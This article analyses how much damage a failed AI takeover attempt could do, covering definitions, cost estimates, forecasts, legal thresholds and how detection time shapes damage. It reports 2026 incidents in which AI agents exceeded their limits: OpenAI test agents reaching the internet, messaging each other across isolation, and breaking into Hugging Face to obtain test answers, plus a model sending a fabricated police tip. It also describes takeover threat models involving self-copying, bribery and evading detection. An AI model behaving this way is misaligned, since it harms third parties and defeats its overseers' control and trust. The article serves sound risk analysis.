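# How much damage could a failed AI takeover attempt do?

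## What is a failed AI takeover attempt, and what would bound its damage?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which one or more AI systems gain lasting power over humans against their will. A takeover attempt is any action by AI systems to gain such power. It fails if humans keep or regain control of their future, regardless of their losses. Most research on the subject is about how to prevent a takeover or how likely one is to succeed. Far less of it covers how many people could die, or how much wealth could be lost, in an attempt that humans stop.

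Writers define "takeover" differently. Holden Karnofsky, on his blog Cold Takes, means a literal defeat in which AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, means that AI systems seize effectively all power, excluding power gained through trades they largely honour. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Scheming AIs* (2023), reserves the term for the full disempowerment of humanity. He adds that an AI system might escape onto the internet only to have more freedom and resources. Such an escape is not a takeover attempt, though the people who discover it may be unable to tell the difference.

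A related term, loss of control, has a longer history and a less settled meaning. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues trace the concern back to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. They use the term for scenarios in which nobody controls one or more AI systems any longer and regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition's wording was "no clear path to regaining control", according to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* keeps that older wording and also covers cases where people passively hand over control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is broader still and covers any risk that humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. In *The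 Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Stix and colleagues grade loss of control by severity, and report finding no common, clear definition in the AI literature or in other safety-critical industries.

The 2026 wording is more useful here because it separates costly recovery from impossible recovery. An attempt can count as failed even if humans lose control for weeks or years and regain it at enormous expense, but not if the outcome is unrecoverable, meaning that humanity can never regain control of its future.

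### How an attempt can fail

A failed attempt does the least damage when it is detected early. Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), calls it "correction" when people notice an AI system seeking power and stop it. His easy example is a laboratory that sees a system try to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down, and his hard one is a system that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world. The two cases differ largely in detection time, which is the time between the first harmful act and when someone able to respond learns of it. Akash Wasil and colleagues argue in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) that the best time to intervene is before AI systems start to accelerate their own development.

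A takeover attempt that is stopped inside the laboratory does no damage outside it, but one stopped slightly later may. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, describes an agent in a single data centre that spreads malware before its operators detect and terminate the agent. Stopping the agent doesn't require shutting down a network or a power station, but the damage may still be significant because the malware has already spread.

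Stopping an AI system can mean containing it or eradicating it. Containment keeps it from spreading or acting further, even if copies survive. Eradication removes every working copy and every way the system could return. Gruetzemacher warns that if authorities lift containment before eradication is complete, they are roughly back where they were before containment.

Other attempts would fail because the AI system is not capable enough. According to Bengio and colleagues, a loss of control requires sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives the system enough access to do so. In February 2026, they judged that the systems of the time could not combine the necessary skills over long periods in real environments. Carlsmith points out that even an AI system that outperforms the best individual workers could lose to the best human organisations, which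 would have advanced technology and well-behaved AI systems of their own.

A failed takeover attempt can only damage what the AI system can reach. But a system may be able to cause great destruction without being able to rule, so low capability limits how long it can hold power and only loosely limits the death toll. Carlsmith notes that even a specialised system could be very dangerous within its own field. Greenblatt thinks less powerful AI systems might kill a larger share of people, because they would find it harder to secure a takeover without doing so.

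Dependence on human-run infrastructure limits damage differently, by giving the attacker something to protect. According to Gruetzemacher, an AI system needs data centres, networks, robots, factories, and power generation and distribution to operate on a global scale. The research group AI Impacts estimates that graphics processors, the chips that run most advanced AI, last about five to seven years. Replacing them requires a supply chain that has only a few key firms at each step, and much of its know-how exists only in engineers' heads. An AI system that killed those engineers, or the people who keep the grid running, would destroy its own means of survival.

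A far-sighted attacker that depends on power stations, chip factories and their staff has reason to spare them. It is debatable how long that reason would last. Karnofsky expects that a large population of AI systems could find human allies and secure servers that nobody can switch off, and the scenario from Wasil and colleagues includes research into robots and chip manufacturing for use after a takeover. An AI system could also miscalculate and damage infrastructure it needs. Defenders can exploit the attacker's dependence by shutting infrastructure down, in which case the authorities themselves would cut off services that the attacker had spared.

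Finally, an AI system may act too soon. Karnofsky compares AI systems with a population on the verge of revolt, which mostly avoids isolated, doomed attacks until it sees a real chance of victory. If he is right, capable systems will rarely try until they expect to win, so they will rarely fail, and most of the failures people see will come from weak systems. But Gruetzemacher suggests that a system that knows its developers will soon replace it may take a large risk now, because it will have no later opportunity. A premature attempt spares whatever the later stages of the plan would have damaged, but a system in a hurry could be quite capable, and the processes it has started may continue after it is stopped.

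### What failure rules out

A failed AI takeover attempt is one that doesn't end in human extinction or permanent subjection, but failure rules out very little else. An attempt that killed a billion people would still count as failed if the survivors, with working governments, then shut the AI systems down for good.

The number of deaths does not show whether a takeover attempt succeeded. Greenblatt guesses that a successful takeover would have a 25% chance of causing human extinction and would kill about half of all living people on average. On those numbers, three in four successful takeovers would leave some people alive but without power. He also says that failed attempts along the way could kill many people, especially if there are many separate rogue AI systems, since one of them might benefit from mass death. A scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute,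 argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that extinction would not be easy to bring about. He may be right, but that would not put a useful limit on how many people a failed attempt could kill.

Some outcomes are hard to classify as either failed or successful takeovers. Carlsmith considers a case in which humans cannot dislodge an AI system, or are unwilling to accept the consequences of doing so, and so share power with it. He regards that situation as dire and doubts it would be stable. The attempt counts as failed only as long as humans keep control of their own future, and it may be years before anyone can judge whether they have.

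### Three kinds of upper bound

The definition of failure rules out almost no level of damage. An upper bound, meaning a level that damage will not exceed, therefore needs a separate stated argument, which can rest on a physical limit, on precedent or on a model.

A physical limit holds regardless of the attacker's skill or intentions. A blackout, for example, cannot deprive customers of more electricity than they would have used. If a country uses one terawatt-hour a day (an invented figure), ten days without any power leave at most ten terawatt-hours unsupplied. Physical limits are the hardest to dispute, but they tend to be far above any likely damage, and they often apply to something other than the harm being estimated. Converting the missing electricity into money requires the value of lost load, which is the estimated economic loss for each unit of electricity that customers demanded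 but did not receive. The ten days would cost $50 billion at an invented $5 per kilowatt-hour and $100 billion at $10, but neither figure measures how many patients died.

The largest precedent is the worst event of its type on record. For an attack on a chemical plant, that might be the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India. Because a precedent actually happened, it reflects the improvisation and bad luck that a calculation leaves out. But a future event could break the record, and conditions may have changed since it was set. Gruetzemacher argues that history has no example of a supply chain collapse as large as the one a long loss of digital infrastructure might cause, because earlier networks were less fragile than today's.

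The third approach uses a high percentile of a model's results as the bound. An analyst might simulate 10,000 malware outbreaks, sort them by cost and report the figure that 99% of them stay below. European insurers do something similar when they use models to estimate a one-in-200-year loss and hold capital against it. Losses can still exceed such a figure. In the malware example, 100 simulated outbreaks do, possibly by a wide margin, and the figure depends on how fast the analyst assumed companies would repair their systems. An average is even less suitable as a bound. Greenblatt's 50% averages over extinction and much milder outcomes, so it doesn't limit how bad the outcome could be.

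### Adding up the damage

The total damage from a failed attempt has three parts:

total damage = harm while the AI acts + harm that continues afterwards + harm caused by the response

Gruetzemacher already distinguishes the damage an incident causes from the damage containment causes, and notes that containment damage grows if eradication takes a long time. The middle term is needed because some harm continues after the AI system that caused it has been stopped. Attacker-dependent harm, such as an AI system repeatedly disrupting a payment network, requires the system to keep acting and ends when someone stops the system. Self-propagating harm, such as a spreading virus, grows without further action by the AI system. Epidemiologists describe this growth with the reproduction number, R, the average number of new cases that each case causes. An outbreak grows when R is above 1, whether or not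 the AI system that started it still exists.

In an invented example, an AI system disrupts hospitals and payments for four days before engineers contain it. Malware it released keeps spreading for three weeks. Governments shut down data centres and regional networks for five days to contain the system.

| Part of the damage (all figures invented) | Deaths | Economic loss |
|---|---|---|
| While the AI acts | 1,000 | $20 billion |
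| Continuing afterwards | 500 | $50 billion |
| Caused by the response | 2,000 | $80 billion |
| Total | 3,500 | $150 billion |

The response accounts for more than half of both totals, but governments may still have chosen well. The right comparison is with the harm that the shutdown prevented, which the table doesn't include. An analyst also has to count each death only once. If a patient dies after malware prevents treatment in a hospital that the shutdown had also cut off, the death belongs in either the malware row or the shutdown row, not both.

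### Units, and the trouble with dollar totals

A death count normally covers only deaths that someone has traced to the event. Excess deaths are the deaths above the number expected without the event. If forecasters expect 10,000 deaths in a region in a month and 11,200 people die, there are 1,200 excess deaths, even if doctors attributed only 700 to the disaster. The other 500 may include people who could not reach a hospital. The measure includes indirect deaths that a count misses, but it depends on the forecast, and it falls if the disaster also reduces traffic deaths by keeping people off the roads. For a disease, the infection fatality rate is the share of infected people who die.

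Economic losses are either direct losses to those the event hits or indirect losses that they pass on to customers, suppliers and the wider economy. Lost output is the value of goods and services that the economy would otherwise have produced. It excludes destroyed buildings and equipment, which are losses of existing wealth, and stolen money, which has changed hands. Stolen money does count towards the victim's direct loss.

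These categories overlap, so dollar totals from different studies cannot be added together. Suppose an attack costs a carmaker $100 million in sales, $60 million of which would have gone to a parts supplier. If the carmaker reports a loss of $100 million and the supplier reports a loss of $60 million, the total is $160 million, but the economy has lost only $100 million of output, assuming the supplier buys nothing from anyone else. The loss is smaller if the carmaker works overtime the next month and sells the cars after all. A study that stops counting after a week will miss those later sales.

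The same differences make studies hard to compare, as do some others. One study may report insured losses while another estimates losses to the whole economy. One may give an average and another a worst case, or they may use prices from different decades. A day's blackout will usually cost fewer dollars in a poor country than in a rich one, even where it kills more people. Some studies also put a price on each death and include it in the total. At a hypothetical $10 million per life, the 3,500 deaths in the table would add $35 billion, and quoting the new total alongside the death count would count those deaths twice.

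## What damage estimates have been published?

Few researchers have put a dollar figure on the harm from AI systems that escape human control. Most of the figures come from *The Loss of Control Playbook*, in which Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, collected other people's scenarios and estimated what each would cost. They wanted to define loss of control in a way that governments could act on. They used the dollar estimates to sort the scenarios by severity but didn't estimate how likely any of them is.

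They began with 130 works from academia, think tanks and government agencies. A passage counted as a scenario only if it explained how its outcome came about, through a story or a detailed argument. It also had to fit at least one of four definitions of loss of control, including those in the European Union's code of practice and the International AI Safety Report. Forty scenarios met both criteria. They then dropped those whose outcomes were too vague to estimate the damage, which left 12.

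One published taxonomy sorts loss-of-control events into three classes. A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. Its examples are a coding agent that deleted a company's database against instructions and an OpenAI agent that bought something its user had only asked it to find. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as with human extinction.

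Stix and colleagues put the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion. The figure comes from a 2011 exercise in which the US Department of Homeland Security and other agencies decided how large an event had to be to matter nationally. The agencies chose $100 million in direct losses for floods, earthquakes and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, and $1 billion for cyberattacks on data. Stix and colleagues adjusted the $1 billion figure for inflation. They found no published number for the upper line, where strict loss of control begins, and call their own placement of it illustrative.

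| Scenario | Estimate (range) | Method |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system steals from financial systems | $3 billion ($2–5 billion) | A low reading of "billions of dollars" in the original story |
| An email assistant makes people anxious and distrustful | $6.32 billion a year | Medical costs if 1% more of US adults had an anxiety disorder |
| Three months of partial blackouts in the US and EU | $2.26 trillion ($0.82–3.69 trillion) | Unmet electricity demand multiplied by the value of lost load |
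| Military AI systems provoke clashes between the US and China | $5.5 trillion ($1–10 trillion) | Average of two estimates for a conflict over Taiwan |
| A security system locks staff out of US infrastructure | $13.3 trillion ($1.28–25.4 trillion) | Two hurricanes scaled up to the whole country |
| Terrorist groups release biological weapons with an AI system's help | $14.4 trillion ($13.8–15 trillion) | Average of two estimates of the cost of COVID-19 |
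| Humans shut down an automated economy | $16.7 trillion | The fall in world output from 1929 to 1932, applied to 2025 |
| An AI system releases a highly lethal virus | $120 trillion ($100–140 trillion) | Deaths of 25–35% of humanity, at $50,000 each |
| Human extinction (four scenarios) | $543.5 trillion ($487–600 trillion) | Average of the world's wealth and an earlier estimate that priced lives at $50,000 |

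The eight scenarios above the last row are all bounded, but few of them are failed takeover attempts. The system behind the blackouts is pursuing a badly chosen target for balancing the grid, and the email assistant isn't seeking anything. The theft and the two biological attacks come closer. In the theft, the AI system copies itself, bribes people to approve its code and harasses anyone who objects. But the estimates for these three scenarios cover only the stolen money or the pandemic, not the cost of stopping the AI system.

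The $16.7 trillion scenario is unusual because shutting down the AI systems causes the harm. Companies have handed production to a network of these systems, and humanity has to decide when and how to switch it off. In the original story, by Critch and Russell, decades of economic dislocation are expected even if the shutdown goes well.

### Checking the arithmetic

For the blackouts, Stix and colleagues assumed that 5–15% of electricity demand in the US and EU would go unmet for three months. The low end is about 82 million megawatt-hours, which at $10,000 per megawatt-hour comes to $0.82 trillion, though their table lists it as "$0.82 billion". The high end is 246 million megawatt-hours, which at $15,000 per megawatt-hour comes to $3.69 trillion. The average of $2.26 trillion is correct only if the low figure is in trillions, so the error is a misprint that doesn't affect the result.

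A second inconsistency matters more to their conclusions. A footnote gives the range of the plotted scenarios as $30 billion to $550 trillion, but the theft costs $3 billion and the email assistant $6.32 billion a year. The authors infer from their graph that researchers don't use "loss of control" for events below the $1.4 billion line, but the theft costs only about twice that. Twelve scenarios are also a small sample, and people who write about AI disasters have little reason to describe minor ones.

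The graph makes small events look large. Its scale runs from 0 at $1 to 100 at $550 trillion, and every tenfold increase in cost adds about seven points. The theft therefore scores 64 and extinction scores almost 100, although the estimated cost of extinction is about 180,000 times higher.

### How far the method can be trusted

The estimates depend heavily on which past disaster is used for comparison. The published estimate for the infrastructure lockout, $13.3 trillion, is the midpoint of two figures. The lower figure, $1.28 trillion, is an estimate of what Hurricane Sandy would have cost if it had hit the whole United States as hard as it hit New York and New Jersey. The higher figure, $25.4 trillion, is 87% of US annual output, because Hurricane Maria's damage equalled 87% of Puerto Rico's. The two figures differ by a factor of 20, and there is no particular reason to think the true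 cost lies midway between them.

Hurricanes are also an imperfect comparison for a software failure. They wreck homes and power lines, which a lockout would leave standing. But undamaged parts of a country can help a region hit by a storm, while in the scenario the whole United States is hit and turns to foreign aid. The figure for Maria also excludes deaths.

The two pandemic estimates differ by a factor of eight, mostly because of choices Stix and colleagues made. One original story says only that biological weapons throw "the world into chaos", and they matched it to COVID-19. The other says that "a significant number of people could die", and they matched it to the Black Death, which killed 30–60% of Europeans. They also used the economic cost of COVID-19 for the first estimate but counted only deaths for the second.

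The price put on a life matters even more. The figure of $50,000 per life comes from the legal scholar Richard Posner, who estimated in 2004 that extinction would cost $600 trillion. At that price, $600 trillion represents 12 billion lives, but the pandemic estimate assumes a world population of 8 billion. Using 8 billion for both would cut Posner's figure to $400 trillion. A price of $10 million per life would raise the lethal pandemic from $120 trillion to $24,000 trillion, about 44 times the table's figure for extinction. The largest dollar amounts in the table therefore depend more on the price of a life than on the event.

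The blackout estimate has a different weakness. It applies a value of lost load of $10,000–15,000 per megawatt-hour, which is meant for outages of 8 to 16 hours, to three months of blackouts. A simple check suggests that these values don't suit such long outages. They imply that a three-month blackout of the whole United States would cause a loss of $9.7–14.5 trillion, but the country produces only about $7.3 trillion of goods and services in that time. Either the values are too high for a long outage, or they include losses other than output, in which case the result can't be compared with the estimate based on the Great Depression. For a partial blackout, the values could be too high or too low, since households and firms adapt to planned cuts, which reduces losses, but their reserves eventually run out, which increases them.

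Stix and colleagues give each scenario a single dollar figure, which they use for both severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the AI system from doing more harm and to interrupt any harmful process it has already started. The authors argue that longer events usually cost more, and cite research on blackouts, heatwaves, recessions and banking crises. That is reasonable as a general rule, but using one figure for both measures puts every scenario on the same diagonal line. The graph therefore can't distinguish a brief market crash with large losses from malware that causes small losses but takes years to remove. The authors accept that the two measures aren't always equivalent, but think they are close enough for these 12 scenarios.

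They also say that economic impact may not be the best measure and suggest health or wellbeing as alternatives. When a story didn't say where it took place, they assumed the United States. They left out some scenarios because a single figure would have meant little, and they note that extinction may be overrepresented because its cost is so easy to estimate.

They also describe several estimates as conservative. The conflict figure covers lost trade but not the fighting. The depression figure counts a 15% fall in output for only one year, although the story describes decades of disruption. If output took three years to fall by 15%, in equal steps, the shortfall over those years would total 30% of one year's output, or about $33 trillion.

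These figures are rough central guesses about particular scenarios, not upper bounds, and their ranges mostly reflect a choice between two precedents or two assumptions. They show that informed people take the possibility of multi-trillion-dollar losses seriously even if humanity survives.

### What forecasters have been asked

Forecasters have mostly estimated how likely AI is to cause damage above a given level, rather than how much damage a failed takeover attempt would do. The most recent large survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), was conducted in May and June 2026 and polled AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with a strong record of accurate predictions). The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster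 gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%.

Experts and superforecasters gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, comes by 2031. Experts put the probability of it happening at all at 62%, which implies a chance of roughly 16% by 2031. The most commonly mentioned causes were AI errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks, followed by military systems. An ordinary software failure that killed 50 people would count, so the 62% is weak evidence about takeover attempts.

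The same survey asked about a far larger catastrophe, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the people alive within five years. That would be about 800 million people today. The answers depend on how fast AI improves:

| AI progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

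These are the experts' medians, and they include extinction and successful takeovers. Some forecasters doubted that a catastrophe would get so large, because they expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first. This is effectively an argument about failed attempts, since it assumes that early failures would be visible and that governments would respond in time.

An older forecasting study separated catastrophe from extinction. According to Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*, AI experts gave a 12% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance of extinction. Superforecasters gave 2.1% and 0.38%. Subtracting the medians is only a rough guide, but it suggests that both groups attributed at least three-quarters of the risk to catastrophes that leave survivors, who may or may not still control their future.

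A third group of experts chose a threshold between these extremes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over three rounds. The experts judged that 18 had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 if current trends continued. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or a civilisation-wide intangible harm such as the collapse of privacy, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

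The highest probability was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, a category that includes deception and misalignment. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) described this as a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or of mass harm that could kill millions. That wording is misleading, because a $100 billion financial loss alone would also qualify. The 21.5% figure is also hard to reconcile with the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, which used the same dollar threshold and a much lower death threshold but produced an estimate of roughly 16% by 2031. The intangible harms may explain part of the gap, and the two studies also surveyed different people in different ways.

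The forecasting website Metaculus has a question specifically about malfunctions, *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*. Its forecasters put the chance of an event with at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage at 75% in January 2025 and 80% in October 2025. On a companion question with a threshold of 1,000 deaths or $200 billion, the forecast rose from 25% in December 2024 to 40% in October 2025. Only 36 people had answered that question by December 2024, so a few new forecasters could have changed the forecast a lot.

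A post on the forum LessWrong, *probability of ai caused disaster*, explains that both questions require an AI system to behave unexpectedly. Disasters that a human ordered or that resulted from human negligence, such as failing to monitor the system, don't count. The questions are therefore closer to takeover attempts than the surveys are, but they still include accidents in which the AI system has no goals of its own. The negligence rule might also exclude a real takeover attempt that succeeded for a while because nobody was monitoring the system.

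### Thresholds in law and company policy

Laws and company policies also contain damage figures. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a frontier model that helps with certain weapons, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

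New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, set a much higher threshold. It defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

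California's $1 billion threshold is the level of damage at which a risk is serious enough for the law to require precautions. It is not an estimate of how much damage an incident would do, and an incident could cost a thousand times as much. OpenAI's higher threshold is not an estimate either, so it doesn't mean that the company expects worse disasters than California does.

The thresholds don't even agree on how deaths compare with money. Dividing each dollar figure by the matching number of people gives a rough exchange rate:

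| Threshold | People | Damage | Dollars per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT and Queensland study | 1 million deaths | $100 billion | $100,000 |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | 100 deaths or serious injuries | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Metaculus, lower question | 100 deaths | $1 billion | $10 million |
| SB 53 | 50 deaths or serious injuries | $1 billion | $20 million |
| Metaculus, higher question | 1,000 deaths | $200 billion | $200 million |
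| Forecasting Research Institute survey | 50 deaths | $100 billion | $2 billion |

The people who set these thresholds probably never meant them as exchange rates between dollars and deaths, but the differences between them affect how to read the forecasts. In the MIT and Queensland study, a costly event would usually reach the financial threshold long before it killed a million people, so a high probability may mostly reflect expensive events. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, a deadly event would usually reach the threshold of 50 deaths long before it cost $100 billion, so a high probability may mostly reflect accidents with a few dozen deaths.

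## How much depends on the time to detection and containment?

The same attack can do very different amounts of damage depending on when someone stops it. Stix and colleagues argue that longer events usually do more damage. Delay is the main driver of damage for some harms, but for others, most of the damage happens before anyone could react, or little happens even after months.

In the simplest case, an AI system does harm at a constant rate, so the total damage is proportional to the time before it is stopped. If it disables 1,000 office computers an hour, stopping it after 12 hours instead of 24 halves the total from 24,000 computers to 12,000.

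Malware that copies itself behaves differently. If every infected machine infects one more each hour, the number of infected machines doubles hourly:

infected machines = starting number × 2^(time ÷ doubling time)

If the number of infected machines doubles every hour, ten become about 41,000 after 12 hours and 10 million after 20. Stopping the spread one hour earlier always halves the total. But the outbreak looks minor early on, and a responder who finds 160 infected machines after four hours may reasonably have other priorities.

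The doubling can't continue forever, because the malware runs out of machines to infect. As it spreads, more of its attempts reach machines that it has already infected. The standard model for this is the logistic curve:

infected machines = V ÷ (1 + (V ÷ starting number − 1) × 2^(−time ÷ doubling time))

V is the number of vulnerable machines. The table compares the three patterns, with V set at an invented 1 million.

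| Hours until someone stops it | Constant rate, 1,000 an hour | Doubling hourly, no limit | Doubling hourly, 1 million vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4,000 | 160 | 160 |
| 8 | 8,000 | 2,560 | 2,550 |
| 12 | 12,000 | 41,000 | 39,000 |
| 16 | 16,000 | 655,000 | 396,000 |
| 20 | 20,000 | 10.5 million | 913,000 |
| 24 | 24,000 | 168 million | 994,000 |

In the last column, the benefit of stopping the malware an hour sooner depends on how long it has been spreading. Stopping it at hour 4 instead of hour 5 saves about 160 machines, at hour 16 instead of hour 17 about 171,000, and at hour 23 instead of hour 24 only about 6,000. A company that cut its detection time from three days to two would save almost no machines.

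This only applies to harm that happens once per machine, such as erasing a disk. If each infected machine also costs money for every hour it is out of service, the losses from a million machines keep growing after the spread has ended, and each hour of delay adds the same very large amount.

Preparation helps in both cases. Suppose companies had already repaired the flaw on half of the million machines. The malware could then infect at most 500,000, however late the response. If it picks its targets at random, only half as many of its early attempts would succeed, so infections would double every two hours instead of every hour, giving responders more time. After 12 hours, it would have infected about 640 machines instead of 39,000.

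### Outbreaks faster than any response

The Slammer worm of January 2003 is the standard example of malware that spread faster than people could respond. A 2003 study by David Moore and colleagues found that the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds during the first minute. Infections by the Code Red worm of 2001 had doubled about every 37 minutes. Slammer reached more than 90% of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes and infected at least 75,000. Its growth slowed partly because its own traffic clogged the networks.

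Nobody could have diagnosed Slammer and organised a response in ten minutes. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw six months earlier, and only installing it beforehand would have saved most of those machines. A fast response still helped, because Slammer did its damage mainly by flooding networks, and operators who blocked its traffic sooner had shorter outages. Responders can save much less when malware destroys data as it spreads, as NotPetya did in 2017, at a cost of roughly $10 billion.

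Slammer is evidence about malware rather than AI systems, because it was a tiny program that made no decisions and exploited a single flaw. An AI system could look for a new flaw after defenders repaired the first one, which would raise V during the attack. It might also spread slowly to avoid detection. The logistic curve assumes a fixed number of targets and a constant doubling time, so it would be a poor guide to such an attack.

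### How long intruders stay unnoticed

The best-known figures on detection time come from M-Trends, an annual report by Mandiant, a security company owned by Google. In Mandiant's 2024 investigations, covered in the 2025 edition, the median intruder had been inside a network for 11 days before the victim found out, down from 416 days in 2011.

The 11-day figure combines three kinds of cases. When the victim's own staff found the intruder, the median was 10 days. It was 26 days when an outsider such as the police told the victim, and 5 days when the attackers announced themselves, usually to demand a ransom. Part of the improvement since 2011 therefore reflects the rise of ransomware, whose operators want the victim to know about the attack. An AI system trying to gain power would have strong reasons to hide, so the longer figures are a better guide to how long it might go undetected.

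Mandiant sells help with intrusions, and its data comes from organisations that needed that help. Its figures leave out intrusions that nobody found and small ones that companies dealt with themselves.

Cutting the median time to detection from eleven days to five would help against theft, spying or quiet preparation, where the intruder gains a little more every day. It would not help against malware that doubled hourly, which would infect every vulnerable machine long before even five days had passed.

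### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. According to OpenAI, the agents were trying to solve the cybersecurity tests it had set them. The incident is an unusually well-documented case of AI systems acting outside their limits while their developer failed to notice. It was not a takeover attempt, since nothing suggests that the agents were trying to gain lasting power over humans.

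| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent writes an unexpected file to an internal OpenAI system, the earliest such act that OpenAI has confirmed |
| 12 May | An agent leaves a message for other agents |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and an OpenAI team notices such activity at around this time |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and responders decide that the test can continue |
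| 5 July | After an outage, another alert leads OpenAI to take the affected system offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI learns that its agents were responsible |
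| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the family of research models behind most of the attack |

Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on a Thursday, the company said it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which means within about five days of the break-in. OpenAI's decisive alert came just over eight days after the break-in began and six days after it ended, so its containment measures came too late to limit the damage at Hugging Face.

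The attack was much faster than the response. The agents had administrator access to several groups of servers within 13 hours of first running their own commands on a Hugging Face machine. ThreatCluster's *AI-Driven Intrusion at Hugging Face*, which summarises the company's later analysis, reports about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, starting on 9 July, or an average of one every 22 seconds. At that rate, an hour's delay in approving a shutdown would have given the agents time for about 160 more actions.

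According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 of them took part in the attack. The number of agents comes from the *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices for it. One of them, Greenblatt (2026), notes that the count of agents covers only 7–13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as relevant, so it leaves out the activity in May and June.

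Detection time depends on which date counts as the start. The decisive alert came 90 days after 20 April, but eight days after the break-in at Hugging Face. The start date may also move as investigators learn more. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on a talk OpenAI gave in early August, puts the start of the unexpected behaviour at 8 May, but OpenAI's later report contains the file from 20 April.

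OpenAI had several chances to act before 19 July, and it accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. In two cases, staff detected the behaviour but the company did not understand it. On 27 June, responders correctly traced the alert to a cybersecurity test but misjudged how serious it was. On 5 July, they stopped the activity, but the leaders responsible for incident response didn't grasp the significance of the agents' messages to each other.

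The incident is also evidence against delay being the main cause of damage. Agents misbehaved for three months, yet OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or products, and Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models. The agents took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories, but they were trying to get test answers and a better score, and had little reason to destroy anything. Agents with the same access that were trying to destroy data could have done far more harm in the same three days.

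### Other delays in 2026

Other companies also took months to find or report what their agents had done. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* lists three cases. One of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the police in Philadelphia on 18 July, and nobody noticed for 72 days. OpenAI told the Australian government about a breach 84 days after it happened. Such incidents affected systems including the Medicare portal of Services Australia, which runs the country's public health insurance. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May.

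Only the 72 days are a detection time. The 84 days run until OpenAI notified the victim, and the four months until Google confirmed the breach. Either company may have stopped its agents much earlier, so neither figure shows how long the harm lasted. The piece is also an opinion article by the chief operating officer of Mitiga, which sells incident response, so the argument for better monitoring suits his business.

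His estimate of the frequency of such events is even less certain. He counts about 30 disclosed accounts of unauthorised actions by agents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October 2026, but thinks the true number is probably above 80. He says the agents reached an outside party in about half of the incidents.

Late notification can make the harm harder to measure or repair. Many organisations keep their system logs for only 90 days. After an 84-day delay, a victim with that policy would have six days to save the records from the day of the breach, and after a four-month delay those records would already be gone.

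Detection took much longer in these three cases than Mandiant's median of 11 days, but the comparison isn't fair. Long delays attract attention, while an incident that a company stops within an hour may never be reported. Criminals also often reveal themselves with a ransom demand, which no agent did in these cases.

### From noticing to stopping

After detecting a takeover attempt, responders still have to work out what is happening and who is behind it (attribution), get permission to act, contain the AI system and eradicate it. The damage depends on the total delay, so cutting detection from ten hours to one achieves little if getting permission then takes two days.

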